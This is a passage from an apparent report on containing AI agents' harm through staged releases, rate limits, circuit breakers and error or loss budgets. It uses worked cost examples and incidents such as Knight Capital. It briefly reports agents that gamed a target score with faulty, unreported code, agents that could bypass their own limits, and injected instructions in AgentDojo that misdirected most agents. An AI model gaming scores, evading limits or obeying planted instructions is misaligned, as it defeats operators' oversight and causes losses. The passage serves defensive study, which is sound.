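The formula also assumes a random sample, but operators often choose a first group in which mistakes do little harm. AWS starts in a quiet Region, and for one of its systems Cloudflare starts with customers who pay nothing. The deletion job might likewise start with the test team's volumes. If that team keeps accurate records, the first batch contains no wrong deletions, however large it is, and the operators learn nothing about the other teams' volumes before the agent moves on to them. AWS reduces this problem by making a busy Region its second wave.

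Drawing the batch at random from the whole list is safer than working down an inventory sorted by team, which would make the 33% and 95% figures invalid. With a random draw, the figures hold even if all 40 wrongly marked volumes belong to one team.

A first group can also be unrepresentative because of when or how the trial takes place. Google's release of the new Service Control code reached every region without exposing the fault, because the policy that triggered it did not yet exist. Google also warns that a release at a quiet time of day is unlikely to reveal faults that appear only under heavy load. Similarly, deletions on a Saturday might draw no complaints until Monday. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that people may supervise a pilot more closely than the full deployment, which can hide problems. For example, a person who checks each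 of the first 150 deletions and removes the doubtful ones makes the list look better than it is.

### Which actions can be staged

An operator can stage an action if it consists of many similar parts and the first few reveal something about the others. Bulk edits and purchases, mass messages and configuration changes usually qualify. An agent can send a notice to 200 of 10,000 customers and check the replies, apply a setting to one server first, or order 10 of 500 laptops and inspect them. The parts need not be reversible. If the notice turns out to be faulty, the agent cannot recall the 200 messages, but it can avoid sending the notice to the other 9,800 customers.

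Staging can itself cause errors when the parts of an action depend on each other. If an agent pauses halfway through converting prices from dollars to cents, any program that reads both halves will get some prices wrong by a factor of 100. Before each release, AWS runs old and new code side by side to catch a related problem, in which the new code writes data that the old code cannot read.

A single wire transfer, disclosure or dropped database table has no smaller part that could serve as a trial. Staging would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single deletion. Splitting a $1 million payment into ten does not help either if nobody notices the wrong account number until after the tenth. Robots have a similar problem, because an operator can't divide a robot arm between programs the way they can send 5% of web traffic to a new one. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026)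 therefore runs the trial version in a simulator alongside the real machine.

Sometimes the operator can put a reversible step before the irreversible one. An agent can rename a table and wait a week before dropping it, so that any program still using the table fails while the data still exists. *Cordon* (2026) presents a more general system that adds a checkpoint for the whole task before its irreversible effects take place. According to the paper, a later check can take into account more of what the agent has done, but may come too late to prevent the damage.

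The final step of a staged release, reversing the change, is also harder for agents. Operators can replace a faulty program with the previous version, but Brooker points out that this does not bring back lost data or make leaked data secret again. Many agent actions can only be stopped, not reversed, and the company bears the loss from the parts already done.

### Evidence from agents

Researchers often recommend staged release for agents but have rarely measured its effect. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that operate networks and other computer systems, advises that an agent should try a change on a small part of the system (a canary), check the result and only then extend the change. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviewed reliability practices for applications built on agents, including rollback, and found that the evidence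 came mainly from testbeds and code repositories. Only one study covered such applications in production.

Some companies already put AI-written changes through their ordinary release process. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, present canaries as protection against faulty AI-written code and report that CloudKitchens uses them for over 80% of its service releases. The figure does not measure how many failures canaries prevent. *AgentX* (2026), which describes agents that write production code for a recommender system, warns that a change switched on by default can affect live traffic before anyone reviews it.

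*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) shows why the effect is hard to measure. Its agents improved a search engine's ranking model, but the company tested the new version online together with many other changes, so nobody could tell how much the agents' work had contributed. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, partly to avoid mixing signals like this. The agents also sometimes raised their target score with faulty code, such as code that made the model larger without reporting it. A good score in the first stage is therefore weak evidence when an agent has been working to raise it.

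The release of a new version of the agent itself can also be staged. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) tested this with upgrades of simulated robot agents. The researchers deliberately crashed the code that collected measurements during the trial, and in all 50 runs the system returned to the old version. When they removed the code that handles such crashes, the trial version stayed active in all 50 runs, even after the trial had ended. A staged release therefore needs a safe default for when its own monitoring fails. Because the researchers caused the crashes themselves, the experiment does not measure how often such a trial would detect a harmful version.

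*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules for agents that rewrite their own configuration. Each update must first pass an offline audit, then run as a canary, a trial with limited traffic, permissions or workload. It becomes permanent only if it meets criteria set in advance. Someone must have explicit authority to stop the trial. The agent may not change itself again during the trial, because the version being observed would then no longer be the one that passed the audit.

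## Rate limits and circuit breakers

A staged release suits a job planned in batches. Rate limits and circuit breakers also apply to the many agent actions that nobody planned, but each is of little use without the other.

### The token bucket

Many rate limits use a rule called the token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online textbook on computer networks, describes an imaginary bucket that holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a minute until it is full. Each action removes one token. (These tokens are counters, unrelated to access tokens or to the pieces of text that language models process.) When the bucket is empty, the limiter can delay the action, refuse it, or let it through marked for someone to check later, though this last option doesn't limit the rate of actions.

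At the start of any period the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and over a time *t* it gains at most *rt* more. Since every action uses one token:

actions in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

Suppose the company in the running example sets a refill rate of 5 a minute and a capacity of 20. In the 20 minutes before the first complaint, the agent can delete at most 20 + 5 × 20 = 120 volumes. At a 2% error rate and $5,000 per error, the expected loss falls from $100,000 to $12,000.

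With the rate limit, the whole job takes 6.6 hours instead of 40 minutes. The staged schedule had a similar expected loss, $13,500, but finished in 130 minutes, so staging is the better choice for a planned bulk job, and the rate limit is a safeguard for jobs that nobody thought to stage.

The limit bounds the total number of deletions but doesn't separately bound the wrong ones. If all 40 volumes in use are at the top of the list, the limit only delays the full $200,000 loss by a few minutes. Without any assumption about the list, it guarantees only that at most 120 × $5,000 = $600,000 is at risk in 20 minutes, compared with $5 million at the original speed.

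An operator can also set the limit from the loss it will tolerate. If it accepts an expected loss of $10,000 before the first complaint, it can allow 100 deletions in 20 minutes, for example with a capacity of 20 and a refill of 4 a minute. If it does not want to estimate the error rate and assumes that every deletion is wrong, $10,000 covers two deletions, which means a capacity of one and a refill of one every 20 minutes. The job would then take about four weeks.

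The textbook chapter also describes using two buckets together, one to limit short bursts and one to limit the long-run average. The second bucket helps when nobody is reading complaints. At 5 deletions a minute, the agent could finish the whole list in a 12-hour night. A second bucket that holds 200 tokens and takes a day to refill would limit it to 300 deletions in that time, with an expected loss of $30,000.

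Giving each agent its own bucket does not limit the company's total. Ten agents that each obey the limit can together delete 1,200 volumes in 20 minutes.

Cloud providers already use token buckets. AWS uses them to keep its service running well and to share it fairly, and they offer customers little protection from their own mistakes. The China edition of AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists a limit of 100 tokens per account in each Region for deleting volumes, refilled at five a second. At one volume per request, an agent could delete all 2,000 volumes in a little over six minutes. The agent in the running example deletes fewer than one a second, so it would never reach the limit.

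For starting and stopping virtual machines, AWS keeps an extra bucket that counts the machines a request affects, so a single request for 1,000 machines uses 1,000 tokens. This detail is worth copying for AI agents. The agent in the mirror accident deleted tens of thousands of files through a script, which a limit on the agent's tool calls could have counted as one action.

### The circuit breaker

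A software circuit breaker takes its name from the electrical switch, as do the rules that halt trading across a whole stock market. It has three states:

- Closed: actions pass, as current passes through a closed circuit, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: the breaker has tripped and refuses every action of that class.
- Half-open: after a cooling-off period, the breaker lets a few trial actions through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

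The operator decides what counts as a failure, how many failures (or what share of failed actions) trip the breaker, and over what period the breaker counts them. A breaker that uses a share also needs a minimum number of actions, since one failure in the first two actions would otherwise count as a 50% failure rate. The operator also sets the length of the cooling-off period and the number of trial actions.

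Engineers commonly use circuit breakers to stop one program from calling another that is already failing. Such failures usually show up within seconds, and a failed call does little harm. But an agent's harmful actions usually succeed. When an agent deletes a volume that is still in use, for example, the cloud provider reports a successful deletion. The breaker therefore has to count some later sign of harm, such as a complaint, and the agent has gone on to other actions by the time that sign arrives.

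Suppose the breaker trips on the second confirmed error, and confirmation takes the usual 20 minutes. At 50 deletions a minute, the agent makes about one wrong deletion a minute. The second comes after two minutes, and the breaker trips after 22. By then the agent has deleted 1,100 volumes, 22 of them in use, for a loss of $110,000. In general:

expected loss = (errors needed to trip + speed × detection delay × error rate) × loss per error

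$110,000 = (2 + 50 × 20 × 0.02) × $5,000

Making the breaker more sensitive barely helps. If it tripped on the first confirmed error, the company would still lose $105,000, because 20 of the errors happen during the delay.

Slowing the agent to a steady 5 deletions a minute changes the result much more. The second error then comes after about 20 minutes, and the breaker trips after about 40. By then the agent has deleted 200 volumes, four of them in use, for a loss of $20,000.

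| Arrangement | Job ends after | Wrong deletions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, and nobody stops the job | 40 min | 40 | $200,000 |
| Rate limit alone, and nobody stops the job | 400 min | 40 | $200,000 |
| Breaker alone | 22 min | 22 | $110,000 |
| Breaker with a rate limit of 5 a minute | 40 min | 4 | $20,000 |
| Breaker alone, errors confirmed in 2 min | 4 min | 4 | $20,000 |

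A circuit breaker also needs a rate limit unless it has a fast signal. The last row shows that if monitoring software caught failed attempts to read a deleted volume and confirmed each error within two minutes, the company could run the agent at full speed for the same expected loss. But that works only for volumes in constant use, and a rate limit still helps when the signal is late.

The half-open state is also risky for agents. Suppose the breaker allows five trial deletions after its cooling-off period. Even if nobody has corrected the list, all five will be correct 90% of the time. It would also take more than 20 minutes for the breaker to detect a wrong one. For actions like these, a person should correct the list and then decide whether to close the breaker, rather than leave that decision to a timer.

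### Limits in cloud operations

Amazon's S3 storage service had a major outage on February 28, 2017, after an engineer investigating a slow billing system ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer was authorized to run the command and was following an established procedure, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more servers. Two systems that S3 depends on lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. AWS had not fully restarted them in its larger Regions for many years, and S3 took over four hours to return to normal.

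AWS concluded that its tool had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It slowed the tool down and added a floor that prevents it from taking any system below its minimum required capacity. The slower speed gives people time to notice a mistake, and the floor still applies if nobody notices. A floor works when the parts are interchangeable, as servers often are. It would not help with the volumes, because no other volume can replace the one that holds a team's data.

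Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, limits its own automatic repairs. When a machine stays unreachable for five minutes, Kubernetes starts to evict its pods, shutting them down so that replacements can start elsewhere. By default, it does this for at most one machine every ten seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Nodes*. Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a Pod Fails to Be Evicted?* identifies the mechanism as a token bucket.

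If at least 55% of the machines in a zone appear unhealthy, Kubernetes slows evictions to one machine every 100 seconds, or stops them in clusters of 50 machines or fewer. If every machine in every zone appears unhealthy, it treats this as a failure of its own connection and evicts nothing. This is close to a circuit breaker on top of a rate limit, and the same reasoning applies to agents that repair systems. When almost everything seems broken at once, the monitoring may be at fault, and a mass repair could cause an outage.

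A second Kubernetes limit caps how many copies of a program may be down at the same time. The owner might require that at least two of three copies stay available. Kubernetes then refuses any eviction that would leave only one, until a replacement is running. Copies lost to hardware failure count as down, although the limit cannot prevent such losses. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* warns that deleting a copy (a "pod") directly bypasses the limit, so the limit constrains an agent only if the operator denies it permission to delete pods.

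*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends rate limits and circuit breakers for agents that manage Kubernetes, but reports no measurements. It lists repair loops that repeatedly restart a service as one of the threats to contain. One sample policy stops agents from reducing a program to zero copies, but would still allow a cut from 50 copies to one.

### Knight Capital and pre-trade limits

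On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the fault. Knight had installed new code over several days, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held old code for a discontinued function, and orders for a new stock exchange program activated it. The old code could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.

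Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop would have tripped almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

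A US regulation already required automatic controls. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. As the order describes it, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block two kinds of orders before they reach the market:

- orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, in total, for a customer or for the broker itself
- erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates

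The rule thus combines a cap on each action, a cap over a short period and a cap on the total. A company could set the same three caps for an agent that buys supplies. The broker's chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply. The rule was already in place but did not prevent Knight's loss. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

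According to the order, some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits that ignored orders still waiting to execute. An agent can likewise start many actions before the first one finishes, so a limiter should count each action against the limit when the agent requests it rather than when it finishes.

### Why a spending cap does not limit harm

Many agent systems already have a different kind of numerical limit, a cap on model use. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents used models more than their operators intended. Khan selected popular open-source agent projects on GitHub that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs, then searched their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". The search produced 167 candidates. Khan kept 110, from 21 projects, and classified 63 as confirmed incidents. Most of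 the other 47 are requests for a cap or acknowledgments by developers that one is missing.

The most common cause, found in 27 of the 110 entries, is an agent that kept retrying a failed step. Another 22 entries involve costs that operators could not see properly, and 13 involve agents that sent the model more and more text as they worked. In 12 entries the software had no suitable cap, and in 11 the problem arose when one agent delegated work to others. The remaining 25 involve growth in stored data, settings that the software silently ignored, and images that inflated the input. These groups are only a rough guide, because when two people sorted the entries independently, their agreement scored 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

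The catalogue shows that overruns recur across separate projects, but not how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for having the problem and nobody knows how many runs took place without an overrun. It also omits closed-source products. It has 52 entries from 2025 and 25 from 2024, but Khan does not treat this as a rising rate, because the number of agent projects grew too. Khan found no overrun that a safeguard had stopped before any user paid for it, but this is little evidence of how well safeguards work, since people rarely file bug reports about prevented overruns.

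Khan also tested several kinds of caps. Limits on the number of steps controlled cost poorly, and spending reached as much as 1,395% of the intended maximum. Tools that checked the cost after each call let one call exceed the cap before they stopped the agent. A version that estimated the cost first and refused calls that would exceed the cap never went over. Only this last kind of check is useful for an agent that can delete things, because a single action over the limit may do the damage the limit was meant to prevent.

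Even a perfect cap on tokens or computing costs does not cap harm, because one cheap call can delete everything. No realistic spending cap would have blocked the single command that deleted PocketOS's database. The largest loss in Khan's catalogue is about $2,150, less than half the cost of one wrong deletion in the running example. Spending caps do limit runaway bills, and they eventually end a loop that is also doing damage.

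### Limits that block a repair

A limit can also cause harm by stopping an agent at the wrong moment. An agent that runs out of tokens after moving half of a service's traffic away from a faulty server may leave the service in a worse state than before. Step limits have the same problem. Khan quotes a developer of OpenAI's agent toolkit on how the toolkit handles an agent that reaches its limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

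The limiter can avoid some of these cases by reserving tokens for the whole repair before it starts. If a repair needs 12 actions and the bucket has 8 tokens left, the agent should wait 48 seconds for the other 4 at the refill rate of 5 a minute. The reservation should also cover the steps needed to undo the repair.

Undoing a mistake is harder to allow for, because the bucket is empty when the agent needs it. Suppose an agent changes a setting on 120 servers in 20 minutes, using every token, and then has to reverse all the changes. If the bucket refills at 5 tokens a minute, the reversal takes 24 minutes, and the fault continues in the meantime. A tripped breaker that refuses every change would block the reversal.

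Reversals therefore need a separate allowance, but an unlimited one would be dangerous. When Knight's staff tried to fix the trading fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. A safer exemption would let the agent reverse only its own recent changes, restore only the recorded earlier state, and start with a few items. At Knight the earlier state was the dangerous one, so this exemption would have helped only if someone had checked the first server before continuing.

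Kubernetes provides a milder example of a limit that blocks urgent work. In a scenario from its documentation, an administrator needs to restart three machines to fix an operating system bug. The administrator has emptied one machine and is emptying the second when the cluster runs out of room for a replacement pod. Kubernetes blocks the next eviction because too few copies of the program would remain, and the repair cannot continue until the administrator adds a machine. The block protects the program's users, but it also prolongs their exposure if the bug is a security hole.

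A program that keeps retrying after a refusal can cause more problems. In Red Hat's bug report *4.1.4 cluster creating 400+ eviction requests a second* (2019), one engineer guessed that the requests came from software trying to remove many machines at once with nowhere to put their pods. AWS recommends that programs wait longer after each failed attempt and give up after a set number.

When evictions stay stuck, Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* suggests either pausing the automation and investigating, or waiting a while and then deleting the pod directly, which bypasses the limit. A person who understands the situation may have good reason to delete the pod directly, but an agent should not be able to, because it could then bypass its own limit whenever the limit interfered with its task.

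## Error budgets that set an agent's autonomy

A circuit breaker reacts to failures within minutes or hours, while an error budget counts them over weeks. An error budget can also loosen control, because a team or agent that makes few mistakes keeps its freedom to act.

### Google's error budget

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its first handbook on reliability, presents the error budget as a way to settle a recurring argument between developers and reliability engineers over how often to change a service. They disagree because Google judges developers largely on how quickly they release new features and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails. With an error budget, the two groups agree on a service level objective (SLO) in advance. An independent monitoring system counts the failures, and developers may keep releasing changes until the failures exceed what the objective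 allows.

A 99.9% objective over 30 days allows the service to fail 0.1% of the time, so its error budget is 43.2 minutes of complete outage. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is almost always working. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes a game service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all changes, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems, until the service meets its objective again. According to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so halting them makes sense. Google also mentions a gentler version, in which the team slows releases as the budget runs low.

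Operators can't wait until the end of the month to learn that the budget is gone, so they track how fast failures use it up. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calls this the burn rate. At a burn rate of 1, failures use exactly the whole budget over the period.

burn rate = error rate ÷ (1 − SLO)

share of budget used = burn rate × time ÷ length of the period

If a service with a 99.9% objective fails 1.44% of its requests, its burn rate is 14.4, meaning it fails 14.4 times as many requests as the objective allows. At this rate, one hour uses 14.4 ÷ 720 = 2% of a 30-day (720-hour) budget, and the whole budget would last 50 hours. Google suggests alerting an engineer immediately when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. If a problem takes three days to use 10%, an engineer can look at it the next working day.

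### From requests to decisions

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the same arithmetic to the decisions an agent makes:

budget = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

Their budget counts conventional failures along with hallucinated actions, actions outside the agent's scope, breaches of policy and cost overruns.

In the running example, a 99.9% objective allows two wrong deletions in 2,000. The actual error rate is 2%, so the burn rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20, and the agent uses up the budget after about 100 deletions. At 50 deletions a minute, this happens in two minutes, long before the first complaint. Within a single job, an error budget of two therefore has the same effect as the circuit breaker that trips on the second confirmed error, and the company again loses $110,000.

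An error budget works better when the same work is spread over a longer period. Suppose the agent deletes 2,000 volumes over 30 days, or about 67 a day. At a burn rate of 20, it uses up the budget in a day and a half but deletes only about one more volume during the 20-minute detection delay. The company stops it after two wrong deletions and loses about $10,000. Error budgets therefore suit steady work in which few actions happen during one detection delay. A fast bulk job still needs a staged release or a rate limit.

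The company also has to decide what counts as an error. A failed web request is easy to recognize, but deciding whether an agent exceeded its instructions often takes judgment. In the SABench study described earlier, reviewers reached no clear majority on about a quarter of the changes. With a budget of two errors, one disputed case can decide whether the agent keeps working. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes about the calculation go to the company's chief technology officer.

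People may well also disagree about whether mistakes that began elsewhere should count against the agent's budget. In the running example, the agent followed its instructions, and the wrong deletions came from a faulty inventory. Google counts network and data center failures against a service's budget even when the developers did not cause them. The company should likewise count the wrong deletions, because stopping the agent limits the loss whoever is to blame.

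### Letting autonomy follow the budget

Telukunta and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy should depend on how much of its budget remains. Operators would give the agent more scope while the budget is healthy, move it toward human review as the budget runs down, and stop any further expansion once it is gone. In symbols, *a*(*t*) = *g*(*B*(*t*)), where *a* is the level of autonomy at time *t*, *B* is the remaining budget, and *g* is any function that never decreases as *B* grows. The formula leaves the actual levels to the operator. For the month-long version of the deletion job, they might look like this:

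| Confirmed wrong deletions in the past 30 days | Budget left | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Delete up to 100 volumes a day |
| 1 | 1 | Delete up to 20 volumes a day |
| 2 or more | 0 | Propose deletions for a person to approve |

This rule gives a new agent the most freedom when the company knows least about it, because an agent that has made no errors yet has a full budget. The budget also refills as old errors pass out of the 30-day window, which would return the agent to full speed even with the same faulty inventory. Thurgood's policy deals with this refill problem by requiring the team to work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error caused it to exceed the budget. For an agent, the company could keep scoring the deletions it proposes during the review period and restore its freedom only after enough of them have been correct.

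*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* uses the error budget of the service that an agent repairs, rather than a budget for the agent's own decisions. It suggests that the surrounding system should allow an action only if it meets conditions such as these:

- The service's slow responses (the 99th percentile) will very probably stay within a set time.
- The service will still have a set minimum of its error budget after the action.
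- The action affects no more than a set number of users.
- Critical services will remain reachable.

These checks take place before the action, so they depend on a forecast. They could also block a repair that would end an outage, because the service may already have less than the minimum budget, and the second condition would then rule out every action. Google's policy exempts urgent fixes for this reason. An agent would need a similar exception, for example for repairs predicted to leave the service better off than doing nothing.

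*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) limits an agent's autonomy by three budgets at once: money, risk and human attention. The risk budget includes error budget use, the expected harm of a failure, its blast radius and whether anyone can reverse it. The attention budget matters because moving an agent to human review creates work. At one minute each, the 2,000 deletions would take one person over 33 hours to review. If several agents used the same faulty inventory, they could all lose their autonomy at the same time, and reviewers would either fall behind or approve deletions without really checking them.

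*From Craft to Kernel* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent session a budget with limits on computation and residual risk. The system decides how strictly to check each action based on how critical the action is and how much of the budget is left.

None of the three proposals for setting autonomy includes a test of whether it reduces harm. Telukunta and colleagues classify 62 documented agent failures, the features of 22 software tools and public descriptions of 35 deployments, but they do not test the budget rule in any of these three studies. They write that they have run such mechanisms in production, but they give no measurements. The survey calls its conditions proposed examples, and Bhati calls the autonomy budget a hypothesis. Software for agent error budgets exists, which makes the idea easier to test but is not evidence that it works. Microsoft (2026) released an open-source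 toolkit that includes such budgets, and Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* specifies how to use them.

### Where the analogy fails

An error budget counts failures after they happen. This is usually acceptable on a website, because each failed request does little harm and the budget allows many of them. It works less well when the budget is small or the failure is large. In Google's example of a service with a 99.999% monthly objective, a total outage would use the whole budget in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems could raise an alert. Google's solution is to design the service so that a total outage is very unlikely. If operators release a faulty change to only 1% of users, the same budget lasts 43 minutes. An error budget for an agent also needs another limit on how much can go wrong before failures are counted. One alternative is to deduct from a budget before each action, as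 loss budgets do.

Error budgets also count every failure equally, however much harm it does. In the deletion job, a wrongly deleted test disk and a wrongly deleted customer database each use half of the budget. Google acknowledges that failures differ in severity, and gives the example of an application that stores contacts. The number of errors may be the same whether some profile pictures fail to load or a user sees someone else's private contacts, but Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down for the second fault.

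Error budgets fit data loss especially badly. Google's *Data Integrity* points out that 99.99% uptime allows about an hour of downtime a year, which most users would accept, but if 99.99% of the bytes in a two-gigabyte file are good, up to 200 kilobytes are corrupt, which is enough to ruin most documents, programs and databases.

The most serious problem is that an agent's worst harm may come from one rare event. Suppose a different inventory is nearly perfect, but one deletion in 10,000 destroys a $5 million database. In a month of 2,000 deletions, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.0001 × $5 million = $1 million. Yet the chance of no such accident in the month is 0.9999^2,000, or about 82%. The agent then ends the month with a full budget, and the rule leaves it with the most autonomy. When an accident does happen, it counts as one of the two allowed errors, so the agent may continue.

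Error budgets work poorly for agents that make few decisions, even when all errors are equally harmful. If a service receives 10 requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of a 30-day budget at 99.9%. At the same objective, an agent that makes 500 decisions a month has a budget of half an error, so its first mistake exceeds it. Google's suggested remedies for services with little traffic include adding artificial requests, pooling related services and lowering the objective. An operator could give an agent test tasks or combine the records of several agents. But successes on test tasks can hide failures on real ones, and a pooled budget can hide one bad agent. Ten agents that each make 2,000 decisions share a budget of 20 errors, and a single agent could make all 20 without exceeding it.

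### How much a clean record proves

Before giving an agent more autonomy, an operator needs to know how many error-free actions are enough. The operator can calculate this with the statistical rule of three, using the same arithmetic as for the trial batches of a staged release. If the error rate is *p*, about 3 ÷ *p* actions have a 95% chance of including an error. So after *n* actions without an error, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

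Telukunta and colleagues apply the rule of three in one of their studies. None of the 35 deployments they examined had publicly documented controls on how agents affect each other, so they conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 8.6% of similar deployments have them (3 ÷ 35).

A 99.9% objective requires an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and an agent needs about 3,000 error-free actions to show that it meets this. Deleting all 2,000 volumes without a mistake would only show a rate below 1 in 667. If the agent makes one error, it needs about 4,700 actions. The table shows how long the evidence takes to collect at 2,000 actions a month.

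| Error rate to rule out | Error-free actions needed | Time at 2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 125 years |

An agent's clean record can support a claim about common errors within weeks. But ruling out an accident that happens once in 10,000 deletions and destroys a $5 million database takes more than a year of operation, and by then the accident has probably happened.

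The rule also assumes that the actions are independent, that someone would have noticed every error, and that future work will resemble past work. The last assumption often fails for agents. According to Google's *Testing for Reliability*, which covers software in general, engineers can predict a system's reliability from its past only if nothing has changed or if they can confidently describe every change. This condition is hard to meet when an operator replaces the model inside an agent, because nobody can list all the ways the new model behaves differently. The safe course is to restart the count with each new model version. If the company in the example switches models every month, it never reaches 3,000 actions with any of them.

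The software around the model matters too. In the earlier tests of coding agents, the same model overstepped far more often in one program than in another. In the running example, a new inventory is also a reason to start again, because the error rate depends on the inventory and hardly at all on the agent.

Bhati lists this as an open research question and suggests that operators keep versioned evidence and replayable recordings. An operator could run a new model on 3,000 recorded tasks in a sandbox before it acts on real systems. That would shorten the wait, but only for the kinds of situations in the recordings.

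### Weights, classes and recoverable errors

Operators can fix some of these problems by changing how the budget counts errors. For example, they can weight errors by severity, so that wrongly deleting a test disk counts as one point and wrongly deleting a customer database counts as 1,000. The accident in the earlier example would then exceed the budget many times over, and the agent would lose its autonomy at once, but only after the database was gone. Weights therefore make the record more accurate but don't prevent the first serious loss, and someone has to choose them before knowing what the agent will break.

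Separate budgets for different classes of action also keep a large number of harmless actions from hiding harmful errors. Suppose the agent makes 98,000 harmless queries while it deletes the 2,000 volumes. A single 99.9% objective over all 100,000 actions allows 100 errors, so the 40 wrong deletions would be within budget. The same objective applied only to the deletions allows two errors. Google similarly sorts requests into five classes, with objectives ranging from 99.99% for critical requests, such as logging in, to none for functions that users never see. It advises against setting separate alert rules for every service, because a hundred sets of rules would be too much work to maintain.

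Bhati likewise recommends increasing autonomy separately for each class of change, so that an agent with a good record on documentation isn't allowed to change payment systems on that basis. But each class contains fewer actions, so the 3,000 error-free ones take longer to collect. They take longest for rare and dangerous actions, where the evidence matters most.

The most convincing reply is to use error budgets only for mistakes the company can undo, and to control the rest through permissions or approval. The autonomy levels in Podala Narasimha's framework do this for destructive actions. An agent needs approval to delete anything in a development or staging environment, and it may not delete anything in the live environment, however well it has behaved.

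That rule would forbid the volume job, but the company could make the deletions reversible. The agent would mark volumes as deleted, and a separate program would erase them after 48 hours. *Data Integrity* describes this "soft deletion" as the first layer of defense against accidental loss. If restoring a volume costs $500, two errors cost $1,000. Even the full-speed job, which makes 22 wrong deletions before the second complaint, would cost $11,000 instead of $110,000. At that price the company can afford to learn from the agent's mistakes, as an error budget requires.

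The length of the restoration window determines which mistakes the budget can cover. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved corruption or deletion found weeks or months after the faulty software went live. A 48-hour window would not help in those cases, and the agent would still appear to have its full budget until someone discovered the loss.

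## Loss budgets shared by many agents

Unlike an error budget, a loss budget is applied before an agent acts. A program deducts an amount, usually an estimate of the action's residual loss, and refuses the action if too little of the budget is left. A single agent can have its own loss budget, but loss budgets are most useful when many agents share one.

### Why separate limits do not add up

In Mohammadi's simulation, 50 purchasing agents each handle one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and a rate limit restricts how many. Their company accepts up to $250,000 of unrecoverable loss over a trading day. On an ordinary day, the agents buy at different times and stay well within that loss limit. Then a supplier's price alert reaches all 50 at once, and each has a good reason to buy immediately.

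If every agent places one order at its cap, the company has ordered $2.5 million of goods without any agent breaking a rule. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so about $625,000 is at risk, two and a half times the loss it accepts.

Lower caps would be safe but would stop ordinary work. Splitting the $250,000 equally would give each agent $5,000 a day. Mohammadi counts each order against the budget at the 95th percentile of its loss, which is 52% of its price, so no agent could order more than about $9,600 of goods a day, and a typical order is $15,000. The shares of agents with nothing to buy would also go unused.

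The same problem can arise with limits that don't involve money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes lending simulations in which every agent passed its own fairness check but the agents together disadvantaged one group.

### How often agents act together

Separate limits would be less dangerous if agents acted independently, because few would then buy on the same day. Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out whether agents act independently. About 22% of the agents' tool calls changed something in the outside world, for example by making a payment or deleting a record.

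Mohammadi first compared repeated runs of 165 tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Agents given the same task chose the same outside actions far more often than by chance. This is weak evidence, since a benchmark task usually has a right answer and competent agents will agree on it. The second benchmark, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in material that agents read while working on different tasks. For the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84% of the agents took the same outside action, and the lowest share was 48%. One poisoned document can therefore misdirect many agents at once. But neither benchmark measures how often agents in a real company meet a shared trigger, so the data don't show that this is "the common case", as Mohammadi claims.

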